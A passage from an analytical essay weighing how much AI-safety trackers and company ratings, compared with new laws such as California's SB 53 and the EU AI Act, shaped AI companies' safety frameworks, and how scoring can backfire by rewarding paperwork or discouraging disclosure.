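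The strongest evidence against the trackers' influence is that the leading companies weakened their promises to pause while several organisations were grading them. SaferAI had already cut Anthropic's rating for an earlier revision, and Anthropic later made a much larger one. The trackers didn't prevent this retreat, though they may have slowed it or made it more embarrassing.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses and then gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. This is weaker evidence about the effect of scoring, because the index had no indicator for military use until the 2026 edition.

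### Trackers or new laws?

The most visible improvement of the past year is fuller safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated theirs as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law among the state laws in force or on the way, and the EU has a code of practice that helps companies comply with its AI Act. OpenAI wrote an entire second framework to satisfy California and the EU, something no tracker had ever obtained.

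We can roughly separate the effect of grades from that of these laws by looking at companies that trackers grade but the laws affect less. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have received poor grades in at least two editions of the index, and none has published a safety framework. This suggests that the laws did more than the grades. However, Chinese companies answer to their own regulators, who do not expect the same public documents. Mistral also does not fit the pattern, since it is based in the EU and has not published a framework either.

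Most of the Seoul signatories that published frameworks did so before SB 53 existed, so the law cannot explain why they published. The companies had promised their governments a framework by a fixed date, and trackers, journalists and officials were all ready to notice if it was missing. The laws better explain why companies later revised their frameworks.

No law required Meta to answer the survey, and answering took the company little effort. A company that keeps a promise to stop development while competitors continue could lose its lead, and four companies gave up or weakened such promises. This fits Chatterji and Toffel's expectation that firms respond to ratings when improvement is cheap. For promises that are harder to keep, the evidence from forests and AI suggests that law works better than ratings.

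Trackers may still deserve some credit for the laws. Encode, whose founder sits on the index's grading panel, supported SB 53 while it was a bill. Climate researchers likewise found that bodies that set standards for companies adopted some of their recommendations. If a tracker's main effect is to show legislators which promises fail, a study of how companies react to their grades won't measure that effect.

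### How scoring can backfire

A company that wants a better grade has most reason to work on what the tracker measures. The institute advises companies on how to improve both their practices and their scores, which does no harm when the same changes improve both. But three of the four indicators in its governance domain concern whistleblowing, while none of the tracker's 37 indicators covers how well a company protects its model weights. A safety manager with a fixed budget could therefore raise the company's grade by improving its whistleblowing policy, but not by making its model weights more secure.

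Trackers that work from public documents also reward companies for what they write, so a longer document can earn marks for its extra detail even if staff do nothing differently. Forest 500 relies entirely on what companies publish on their websites, and the university researchers who scored the White House commitments did much the same. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller AI frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

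Companies can use a high rank as advertising. Anthropic could truthfully tell customers that it came first in the 2026 index and led five of its six domains, without mentioning that its overall grade was a C+. Climate plans have a similar problem. The NewClimate Institute complains that standard-setting bodies often validate companies' strategies without addressing persistent flaws, and a company can then advertise the approval. Trackers can make such selective advertising harder by presenting the grade first and the ranking less prominently.

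Scoring can also lead companies to disclose less. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) lists food makers that campaigners put in a "Hall of Shame", including Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods, which had missed their 2025 deadlines, removed their cage-free policies and stopped reporting. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* accuses six global brands, including Aldi Süd and Wyndham, of abandoning their pledges, in some cases by deleting deadlines from their websites. Nike dropped paper and packaging from its sustainability reporting in 2025, a year after making a commitment on them. These companies may have disclosed less because they were failing rather than because they were scored, but a tracker that punishes only admitted failures gives companies a reason to stop reporting.

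The campaigners treat silence as a fault in itself, which is why their list records "not reporting" alongside a missed deadline. The yes-or-no scoring of the White House commitments came close to this, since silence and an admitted failure would both have earned zero. Companies lost no points by admitting a failure under that system, but an admission can still give critics evidence, as OpenAI's did about its internal monitoring. A tracker could give partial credit to a company that reports its own shortfall and a date for fixing it, so that a system card that discloses a failure scores higher than one that omits it.
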